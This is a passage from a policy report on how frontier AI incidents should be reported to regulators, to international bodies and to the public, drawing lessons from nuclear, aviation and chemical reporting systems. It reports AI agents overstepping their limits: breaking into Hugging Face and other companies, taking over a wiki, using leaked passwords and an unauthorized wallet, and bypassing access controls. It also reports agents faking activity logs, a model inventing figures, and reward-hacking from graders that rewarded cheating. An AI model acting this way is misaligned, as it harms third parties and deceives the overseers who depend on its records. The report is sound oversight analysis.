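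These powers suit a model on sale in Europe, but they are much weaker against an unreleased research model running on a developer's computers in California, because the EU cannot withdraw a model that is not on its market.

The office also depends on what developers choose to tell it. In November, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about, for example, computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The office now has other sources of information through its tools for complaints and whistleblowers and its reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

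### How the Hugging Face incident reached Brussels

OpenAI was the first to see its agents getting out, in late May 2026, but Hugging Face knew before anyone else that it had been attacked. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. Hugging Face stopped the agents and announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible.

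Its co-founder Clement Delangue initially suspected a leading AI lab because the attack was so sophisticated, The Next Web reported. An office in contact with every frontier developer could have asked all of them about it that day. OpenAI made the connection on its own on July 20, so such an office could have saved at most four days. It might have saved no time, since OpenAI's incident leaders didn't yet understand what their agents had been doing.

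OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, as Fischer and Presta write. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before the incidents became public. If that is right, OpenAI probably told the Commission on July 20 or 21, well within the Code's five days. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then, so the report could not have helped the company much. It could have helped the AI Office warn other European companies, but there is no public sign that the office did.

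The report's contents are also not public. According to the account in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. The office has not published its reasons, but its follow-up questions suggest what was missing. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

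The question of where the EU was affected is complicated. Hugging Face is based in New York, but it has French founders and a Paris office, and European companies store models on its servers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers in general on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by October 9 the European Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. That day, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss-of-control incidents.

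No formal proceedings had begun by December 6. They could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. News reports and Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, which is a fair description, though it is too early to use the word in its legal sense.

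That was 138 days after OpenAI's public notice. A fine might make developers more careful, but it doesn't help a company under attack. The same is true of the American inquiries. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents may miss the decisions of the managers who set up the tests. The AI Office's questions about risk assessment and security practices are at least a step in the right direction.

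### Whether OpenAI had to report

The Hugging Face incident doesn't clearly meet the act's definition of a serious incident. There is no public evidence that anyone was hurt, and Hugging Face recovered, so any disruption was reversible. The stolen code and the cost of repairs might amount to serious harm to property. A leak of personal data might breach laws that protect fundamental rights, but none is publicly known.

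Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it did, but warn that future incidents may not qualify. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it. They add that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. OpenAI's commitment under the Code is clearer, because the Code sets a specific deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a signatory's models, and this was one.

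The act may also not apply here because it exempts research, testing and development of a model before its release. OpenAI was using its flagship model, Sol, and a more capable unreleased model that did most of the work. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the act defines that as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside.

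*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers reach in such cases. Stanciuc's sources suggest getting around this problem by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Sol's involvement may also help the Commission, because the exemption covers work done before a model's release and Sol was already on sale. No court has ruled on either argument. Legislators could settle the matter by stating that the exemption ends once a model gets into someone else's computers.

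OpenAI's other decisions show how unclear the reporting threshold is. It filed a serious incident report about the dormant German wiki its agents took over. Hennis thinks the act may not have required this report, since it is hard to see serious harm in a disused wiki full of agents' messages. But OpenAI had not filed a formal report about the "RubyGems" incident when a Commission spokesperson spoke to Euractiv for *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. A signatory can report a doubtful case fairly safely, because the Code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing".

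### International bodies outside the EU

Other international arrangements mostly share research or promises. None of them has a legal right to incident reports from developers.

| Body or agreement | Does it receive incident reports from developers? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, by law | Demands information, tests models, restricts them and fines developers |
| International network of AI safety institutes | No | Compares testing methods and runs joint tests |
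| OECD | No, but it collects news reports of incidents | Publishes data and a common reporting format |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Signatories promise to share alerts | Sets voluntary commitments |
| United Nations | No | Convenes governments and summarizes research |

National AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024 whose members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the EU. Staff at these institutes know one another and understand the models, so an official in London who got a worrying report could call a colleague in Tokyo. The call would be voluntary, though, because members have no duty to pass on warnings and the network has no shared emergency desk.

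The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, compiles a database of AI incidents from the news, so it learns of an incident only after the public does. Its 2025 reporting framework lists 29 items that an incident report could include. If governments adopted the framework, they could compare reports more easily. Developers also voluntarily tell the OECD how they manage risks, under a scheme the G7 started. These reports are routine, and nobody would use that channel for an emergency.

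Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines for doing so. OpenAI could keep that promise while the US government remained outside the arrangement. The reported terms also don't designate an office to receive the alerts.

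Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed their initiative and the EU backed it (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. None of these was ready to receive a report in early December.

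### What countries agreed after Chernobyl

The closest precedent for a warning system between governments is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbors. On April 28, workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant set off radiation alarms, and Swedish officials worked out that the contamination had come from abroad. Moscow announced the accident that evening, almost three days after the explosion. Other countries could have used that time to check milk and tell people what not to eat.

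Governments adopted the convention five months after the explosion, and it took effect a month later. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release could cross a border and matter for another country's safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that may be affected. It must give the accident's time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location. It then sends details such as the likely cause, the weather and the protective measures it has taken, and updates them as it learns more.

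The IAEA passes the warning to other countries. Every country must name a contact point, and both these and the IAEA's own must be available at all times. An AI agreement could copy that rule almost word for word.

The convention has a mixed record. More than 120 countries have joined, and the IAEA runs an emergency center and regular exercises. When the Fukushima plant failed in 2011, Japan kept the IAEA informed, but the agency's director general publicly asked for faster and more detailed information. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium at levels too low to be harmful. The evidence pointed to the southern Urals in Russia, where the Mayak plant processes nuclear fuel. Russia denied there had been an accident, and no country sent a notification. The convention does not provide for inspections to check a denial or penalties for a false one.

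Governments also have more reason to hide the theft of an AI model than a reactor accident. Radiation monitors abroad can detect fallout within days, as Sweden's did after Chernobyl, so a government can expect an accident to be discovered even if it says nothing. Copying a model's weights leaves no physical trace that other countries could detect. An AI convention would therefore need another way to uncover incidents, such as protected whistleblowers or outside experts with access to developers' security records.

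### Rivalry, secrecy and weak powers

Rivalry between the US and China is the most obvious obstacle. If American officials suspected that Chinese spies had stolen a model's weights, they wouldn't want to tell an international office what they knew. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement through bodies such as the G7, but Uuk's newsletters describe US opposition to international regulation and President Trump dismissing existential risks from AI as a "hoax".

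The US and the Soviet Union both signed the nuclear convention during the Cold War, which shows that rivals can agree on something narrow. It helped that the convention made reporting accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. An AI agreement could likewise exclude military systems and start with civilian agents that have broken into foreign computers. Neither the US nor China gains much from leaving another country's hospital unaware that a runaway agent is in its network.

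Secrecy is a harder problem when a disclosure contains dangerous knowledge. If a model produced a workable nuclear weapon design, a US company that sent the details to an EU office might break American law. A report to an EU office could also reach national authorities in several of the 27 member states, each of which would then hold a copy. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products, raises a similar concern about software flaws.

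The international notice could leave out the details that would be dangerous to share. For a runaway agent, a foreign government could use the same short notice that the owner of the affected system receives. For a weapons capability, the government may need to know only that the danger exists and what precautions to take. The full method could stay with the developer and a few cleared specialists. Withholding it would make the warning harder to verify, and some governments would ignore a vague message from a foreign company.

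Most international bodies also have weak powers. Like the IAEA, the World Health Organization depends on governments to cooperate, even though the International Health Regulations require countries to report serious outbreaks. The EU is an exception because its members have given it power over a market that developers want to sell in. A global body is unlikely to get that power soon, so it could not replace the owner of the exposed system or a national agency as the first recipient of a disclosure.

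An international office could still warn other countries if the developer's home government might neglect to. The developer would call the victim, if it knew who that was, and also send the office a short notice. The office would forward the notice to the duty contact in every country that might be affected, without asking the US government for permission. This would require a small staff, a tested list of phone numbers and a rule that developers must notify the office. So far the EU has such a rule, but only for its own market, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not require the AI Office to alert anyone outside the EU.

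## The case for telling the public and independent experts

A developer could warn the clinic in Nairobi by publishing a notice, without any international office. A published notice can reach every organization that might act on it, including those nobody thought to call. For example, news of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to discover Claude's break-ins, although OpenAI had not addressed its notice to Anthropic.

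Publication also lets outsiders check both the company and the regulator. Suppose a developer reports an escaped agent to California's emergency office and the report sits in a queue for a month. SB 53 keeps such reports out of public records, so outsiders wouldn't know about the delay. If the developer also published two sentences about the incident on the day it filed, a journalist could call the office and ask what it was doing in response.

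### Who would learn what under the 2024 proposal

Kolt and colleagues propose giving governments, rival developers and independent experts different information. Only governments would learn how a company builds its models, including the data, computing power and methods used in training runs still under way. All three groups, but not the general public, would receive safety test results, reports of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards.

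Suppose testers find that a model still in training can break into a common brand of router. A government agency would receive the finding and details of the training run. A rival developer would receive only the finding, which is enough to test its own models for the same skill. A router specialist at a university would also receive only the finding, and could tell the government how serious the problem is.

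Rivals would receive this information only if they contributed their own, so a company couldn't learn from others' accidents while hiding its own. Experts would need deep knowledge of the field, the ability to spot how someone might exploit a system, and very good information security.

Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories are harder to separate than they look. For example, a new way of training a model to follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial secret. Under the proposal, even rivals and outside experts could receive test results on whether a model can tell a user how to obtain a pandemic pathogen. Telling them that the model can do this is much safer than sharing the test transcript, so a sensible version of the scheme would give most recipients only the yes-or-no answer.

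Independent experts could check a company's claims better than most members of the public could. But they are a weaker check on the regulator, because an expert who has promised confidentiality can't easily tell a newspaper that an agency ignored a warning.

### Models that companies use internally

The public knows least about the models that developers use for their own work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on these models every 90 days, or sooner if they significantly change how they use them. Regulators and trusted evaluators would get the detailed report, and the public would get a high-level version.

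The report would include the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. If that were 5%, the public would probably want to know, and the company would probably prefer to tell only its regulator. Charnock and colleagues leave that choice to the company until the risks of disclosure are clearer. They acknowledge that more work is needed on what should go to the public and what to regulators, but in the meantime the party with the most to hide decides. A legislature could settle part of this by listing a few items that every company must publish.

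Some advocates of public disclosure suggest telling auditors and regulators first about some sensitive facts, such as how an internal model is related to a public one, and telling the public after a short delay. They also acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models. Companies can agree to provide that access, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each did when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment.

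### What companies published in 2026

On September 16, OpenAI opened a public page of reports on model misbehavior, starting with six cases, under a framework that its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes as voluntary. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in one case, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, used one to look for company earnings, and invented the figures it still couldn't find. OpenAI wrote that decisions about AI need evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves".

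A month later the page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. On June 26, for example, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in mid-October, about 16 weeks after the payment. Disclosure after that long is useful to researchers, but it comes far too late to help anyone respond to an emergency.

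The reports also omit facts that other people would need. In a case OpenAI marked as critical, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the website. It may have told the owner privately, but officials who run similar sites can't tell from the report whether to check their own logs.

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, an outside security firm. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July but felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It did not publicly confirm them until September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, as Fischer and Presta note. By then, Google was one of the few major labs that had not disclosed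 a security lapse, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

California's first anonymized summary, due on January 1, 2027, will add a little to the public record. The state says it covers incidents that the emergency office "reviewed" since its previous report, so a report still awaiting review might not appear. A yearly total also can't serve as a warning about a particular danger.

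### What outsiders did with the information

Outsiders uncovered the takeover of the German wiki without help from OpenAI. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the group rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published its findings on September 4. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It also promised a reporting framework, which it released 11 days later.

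According to Representative Pat Ryan, he and Representative Greg Casar had already written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion to ask about similar cases, and the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission confirmed this to the media only three days after the researchers published, and would not say when it had received the report. Without the researchers, the public would not have known about the incident or the report.

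The wiki also shows that information can do little good even when anyone could find it. The agents took over the site in May, but outsiders did not publish an account until more than three months later. If an emergency office had received a copy of the same pages, at least someone there would have been responsible for reading them.

Publication also lets experts test explanations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested on September 11 that automated graders had rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating in earlier training, making them more likely to cheat again. OpenAI's later report on the hospital data fits this idea. Forlini notes that the automated grader in that case did not consistently flag the model's behavior and marked some of its responses correct. The report gave outsiders more evidence to judge the theory, though one badly graded task doesn't prove that rewards for cheating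 caused the Hugging Face attack.

The most detailed findings came from experts with privileged access. METR's investigators established that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which nobody could have learned from Hugging Face's announcement or an archived web page. METR then published its work, so the public benefited from access that only METR had.

### What happened when US factories had to publish their pollution

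AI companies have not been publishing incidents long enough to show whether publicity makes the companies safer. The best-studied comparison is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each year, factories with at least ten employees had to report on any of about 300 chemicals they handled above a set amount, stating how many pounds they released into the air, water and land or sent elsewhere for disposal. The law required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to put the numbers in a public database, but it did not limit the releases.

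Companies reacted even before the EPA released the first national data in June 1989. In 1988, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90% by the end of 1992. James Hamilton of Duke University found in a 1995 study that companies in the database lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of the release. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the 40 companies with the largest falls in share price went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

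Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by roughly 45% between 1988 and 1999. Publicity probably contributed to the drop, but how much is hard to measure. Every state joined the program at the same time, so researchers have no unaffected factories to use as a comparison, and Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990.

Part of the reported fall may also have come from factories that stopped reporting but kept releasing chemicals. A factory might use 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and release 3,000 pounds of it, then use 9,900 pounds the next year and release 2,900. Because it is now below the 10,000-pound reporting threshold for that use, it stops reporting. The public total falls by 3,000 pounds, but the factory's releases to the air fall by only 100. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that such dropouts could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If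 the same share applied nationally, the real fall would have been about 27%.

Other companies may have reported inaccurate numbers. In 2006, de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that the monitors did not always show reductions similar to those the factories reported. For lead and nitric acid, the pattern of digits in the reported figures also suggested inaccurate estimates.

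A public AI incident database would be more vulnerable to these problems. A pound of lead is the same at every factory, but two AI companies may disagree about whether an agent's odd behavior is an incident. A simple count would also give OpenAI's cryptocurrency payment the same weight as the Hugging Face attack. And the EPA had air monitors, while the closest equivalents for AI are victims' logs and volunteers who read abandoned wikis. The inventory is good evidence that publicity can change companies' behavior, but it also shows that companies can respond by changing what they count.

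### Accident scenarios that people could read but not copy

A second US program tested whether the government could publish some dangerous information and withhold the rest. Under a 1990 law, roughly 15,000 facilities with large stocks of hazardous chemicals had to describe their worst-case accident, including how far a toxic cloud could spread and how many people lived within range. The EPA planned to put the scenarios online. The FBI objected that terrorists could search the database for the plants where an attack would hurt the most people.

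Congress stopped the online release in 1999, and the government adopted a compromise the next year. Anyone with identification could visit one of about 50 federal reading rooms, read the scenarios for up to ten facilities a month and take notes, but not make copies. Visitors could also read about facilities near their home or workplace. A separate service told people whether an address might be within range of an accident, but didn't show them the scenario.

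Access to ten facilities' scenarios a month was enough for a family that wanted to know about the plant down the road, but nearly useless to a researcher looking for companies whose scenarios were suspiciously mild. Reading all 15,000 would have taken one person 125 years. The limit made it hard for terrorists to compare plants, but also for the public to check whether the EPA was doing its job.

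The compromise worked best for information that was dangerous mainly in bulk, and AI developers hold some information of this kind. For example, if a company's agents had probed thousands of networks, the company could let each organization check whether its own network was among them without publishing the full list of possible targets. But a reading room would not protect a method for getting weapons advice out of a model, because a visitor could copy the important part into a notebook.

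### Objections to publishing

Most urgent notices don't need to include instructions for misuse. Hospitals can disconnect a vulnerable machine without knowing which prompts led an agent to attack it. Disclosure is harder when a flaw has no patch, because even the product's name helps attackers know where to look. OpenAI withheld Artifactory's name for a week in July, and a longer delay would sometimes be reasonable. A law could let a company wait for a patch, up to a fixed limit. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Public reports should never include methods for making weapons, although confidential channels can leak too.

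Public reports can also cause false alarms. Over seven weeks, four companies separately disclosed break-ins that looked like unrelated escapes. Irregular then confirmed that they were part of one issue, and Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the problem was therefore more about managing a supplier than about what the models can do. OpenAI said its test systems had live internet access because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, while the models had been told they were in a simulation. This is only partly reassuring, since the models still broke into real companies. But one joint notice in late July would have caused less confusion than four separate ones.

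Outsiders sometimes doubt the government's account. Two days after Prime Minister Albanese described the Medicare breach, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the portal's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent might therefore have only followed the site's directions. According to later accounts, it also wrote files to the server, but the doubts were reasonable in September, when neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. A fuller account on the first day could have prevented much of the argument.

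The most serious objection is that companies will look for fewer problems and record less if everything becomes public. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously, and Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies' scrutiny of their internal practices. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* illustrates the incentive. Of the 24 cases this catalog took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may just have recorded more, but a careless reader could conclude that its models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

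Anonymity would help a little, but there are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one was responsible. It would probably be better to require every company to publish the same short list of facts about each serious incident: when it happened, when the company found out, what kind of system it affected, whether the system's owner knows, and what others should check. Engineers' frank opinions about what went wrong could go in a confidential report. Under this rule, Google would have had to publish the facts about its three break-ins without waiting for a reporter to call, and OpenAI would have had to tell officials who run health statistics websites what to look for in their logs.

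## Which powers and skills should the recipient have?

Engineers will write frankly in a confidential report only if they trust the office that reads it. But an office that companies trust because it can't punish them may also be unable to act on their warnings. An office that can fine a developer or suspend its model can do more with a warning, but developers may tell it less.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Where the law makes companies report serious harm, the reports usually go to a regulator. Agencies that cannot punish anyone mostly run voluntary systems for learning from mistakes. Few systems try to do both, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer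 much. A government that wants both may therefore need two channels. Regulators can also have a reason to want fewer reports, since a large number may make them look bad.

Most of the incidents people can learn from are near misses. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and safety researchers agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near misses.

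Mandatory reporting to an enforcer can work well for serious harm. One study found that when companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. The wording of the duty also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, since a developer need not report stolen weights until someone is hurt.

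Another of their examples suggests that people don't always avoid reporting to a regulator. Airlines, pilots and others report an estimated 91% of commercial aircraft's collisions with wildlife to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA can suspend a pilot's license, but it doesn't do so for hitting a bird. People seem to be reluctant to report when they would have to admit their own mistake to someone who can punish it, and most AI incidents worth reporting involve a mistake by the developer.

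### Nuclear plants call a regulator that can shut them down

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US nuclear plants and can order them to shut down, as it did with Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In an emergency, the plant's license holder must make the reactor safe, but the NRC's chair can intervene and direct the work, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Incident Response*. State and local governments protect people outside the site.

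The deadlines are in eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* and, for cyberattacks, in a rule reproduced by FindLaw. These are the main ones:

| Event | Deadline for telling the NRC |
|---|---|
| The plant declares an emergency | Immediately after telling state or local agencies, and within 1 hour of the declaration |
| Staff depart from the plant's technical rules to deal with an emergency | 1 hour |
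| A cyberattack harms safety, security or emergency functions | 1 hour after discovery |
| A cyberattack could have harmed safety functions | 4 hours after discovery |
| The plant's technical rules require a shutdown, or emergency cooling water enters the reactor system | 4 hours |
| A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a fault could have stopped a vital safety system from working | 8 hours |

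Several of these are near misses, so the nuclear industry is an exception to the usual practice of keeping such reports voluntary.

Plant managers might put off declaring an emergency if the declaration starts the clock. A separate NRC rule therefore requires plants to be able to declare one within 15 minutes of the first indications, and to notify state and local agencies within 15 minutes after that. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent, so a developer can take as long as it likes to form the "reasonable belief" that starts its 72 hours.

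A nuclear plant's first call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can be incomplete. The plant must then immediately report any worsening, along with "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep the line open if the NRC asks. A similar clause in an AI law might have prompted a call about the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026.

### What the NRC learned at Three Mile Island

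The NRC was much harder to reach on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *Task No. 5 Chronology and Status* (Bernero, 1979), a draft timeline for the NRC's inquiry, gives the start of the accident as 4:00 a.m. The plant declared an emergency at 6:50 and told the state's emergency agency at 7:02. From 7:10 the plant tried to call the NRC's regional office, but the duty officer and the deputy director were on their way to work. The office got the message when it opened its switchboard at 7:45. By then the plant had been in a general emergency, the most serious category, for 21 minutes.

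Even after the message got through, the NRC knew too little to use its authority. At about 4:30 that afternoon, a senior official told Commissioner Victor Gilinsky that water might not be covering the core and that the NRC lacked the information to recommend anything. Gilinsky warned that they should be careful not to let the company start asking them what to do. Bernero wrote that the agency's emergency plans had never clearly defined its role, and its senior staff spent a lot of time on calls from Congress and the press.

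The local telephone exchange was also overloaded. Afterward, the NRC installed dedicated phones at every plant that connected callers to its operations center when they picked up the handset (Callan, 1998, *Upgrading the NRC Operations Center Emergency Telecommunications System*). By 1990 the aging network cost more than $5 million a year in 1998 dollars. Even so, in June 1998 a tornado at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio damaged the NRC's lines and the phones for calling state and local officials, leaving only the company's own microwave link.

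An AI office could manage with an ordinary phone number and a backup, and its main expense would be staff. The NRC's rules call for at least two qualified people in the operations center at all times, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Like Bonnie Tyler, NRC is Holding Out for a HERO* relayed a complaint in 2017 that the agency was not meeting this requirement. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 staff hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for leave. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for dangerous AI capabilities would have had only 15 staff, so it would probably have to share a night desk with an agency that already has one.

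The NRC has questioned whether every report needs a phone call. Its *50.72 Proposed Rule* would drop several non-emergency reports, including the one for faults that could have disabled a vital safety system. The regulation still required these reports in July 2026.

Nuclear plants report to the NRC despite its power over them, but they would struggle to hide much because the NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating plant. No government has permanent inspectors at OpenAI or Anthropic, although the Australian parliamentary committee has recommended something close to that. The nuclear example is therefore weaker evidence about whether an AI company would report its own problems to a powerful regulator.

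### Pilots send their near misses to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but it had no way to warn TWA's, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

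The FAA started a reporting program in May 1975 and promised a limited waiver of punishment to people who used it. Pilots still didn't trust it. Within a year, the FAA had handed the job to NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, blames the weak record of earlier systems mainly on people's reluctance to describe their errors to an authority that could discipline them. Reynard directed the NASA system, so he had some stake in this conclusion, but the FAA apparently agreed. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as saying its enforcement role would discourage people from using the program.

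A pilot who reports to NASA gets two kinds of protection. NASA removes the names, and the FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the license provided that:

- the violation was accidental;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
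- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

These conditions come from NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA narrowed its original waiver in 1979, and Reynard thinks the broader version would eventually have ended the program. He thinks a reporting system could do without the waiver but not without the promise that the FAA won't use the reports.

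NASA's system for collecting aviation safety reports received 1,464 reports in its first quarter and sent out 130 alert bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the bulletins, even though NASA could not require them to. The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received only 8,846 in February 2026. NASA puts the total at more than 2.3 million reports. The system has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. In 2023, a report led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed planes circling in opposite directions while waiting near the same navigation beacon. The FAA said it would correct the charts.

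The reports are a poor guide to how often things go wrong. NASA doesn't investigate most of them, and the FAA warns that some people may write in to play down their own fault. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their plane dropped in turbulence. Many people never report, and people in some professions are more willing to report than others. The FAA therefore advises against using the data to measure trends, but considers it very useful for spotting hazards.

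NASA's system would also be far too slow for an AI emergency. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, which is fast enough for a report about a confusing chart. But an AI agent could break into a hospital's computer systems and leave before anyone had read the report.

The aviation program is also hard to copy. NASA runs a similar program for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having an independent recipient was evidently not enough to get most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as airlines do, partly because they compete intensely and are reluctant to share technical details. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programs, but they barely exist in AI.

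### The Cyber Safety Review Board could only ask

The Cyber Safety Review Board also lacked the power to punish, but it had much less protection than NASA's system. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021 to investigate major hacks. Its members were government officials and private security experts. It could recommend changes and ask companies for documents, but it had no subpoena power.

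The board still completed a useful review of a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft cooperated with the review, which concluded that avoidable errors by the company had let the hackers in. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, but later found that it had no evidence for it. It corrected the public account in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. A company with less to lose from angering the US government might have ignored those questions.

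The Biden administration asked Congress in 2023 to put the Cyber Safety Review Board into law and give it a limited subpoena power. Congress had not done so by January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can't fine anyone either, but it is established by law and can issue subpoenas. An AI investigator could have the same powers without becoming a regulator. It would still be the wrong place to send an urgent warning, because its work begins after the emergency is over.

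### What officials and firefighters knew in West, Texas

A 1986 federal law requires companies to report their hazardous chemicals every year to the state, a local planning committee and the local fire department. The West Fertilizer Company's report for 2012 listed up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode in a fire. The Texas health department and McLennan County's planning committee both had that information.

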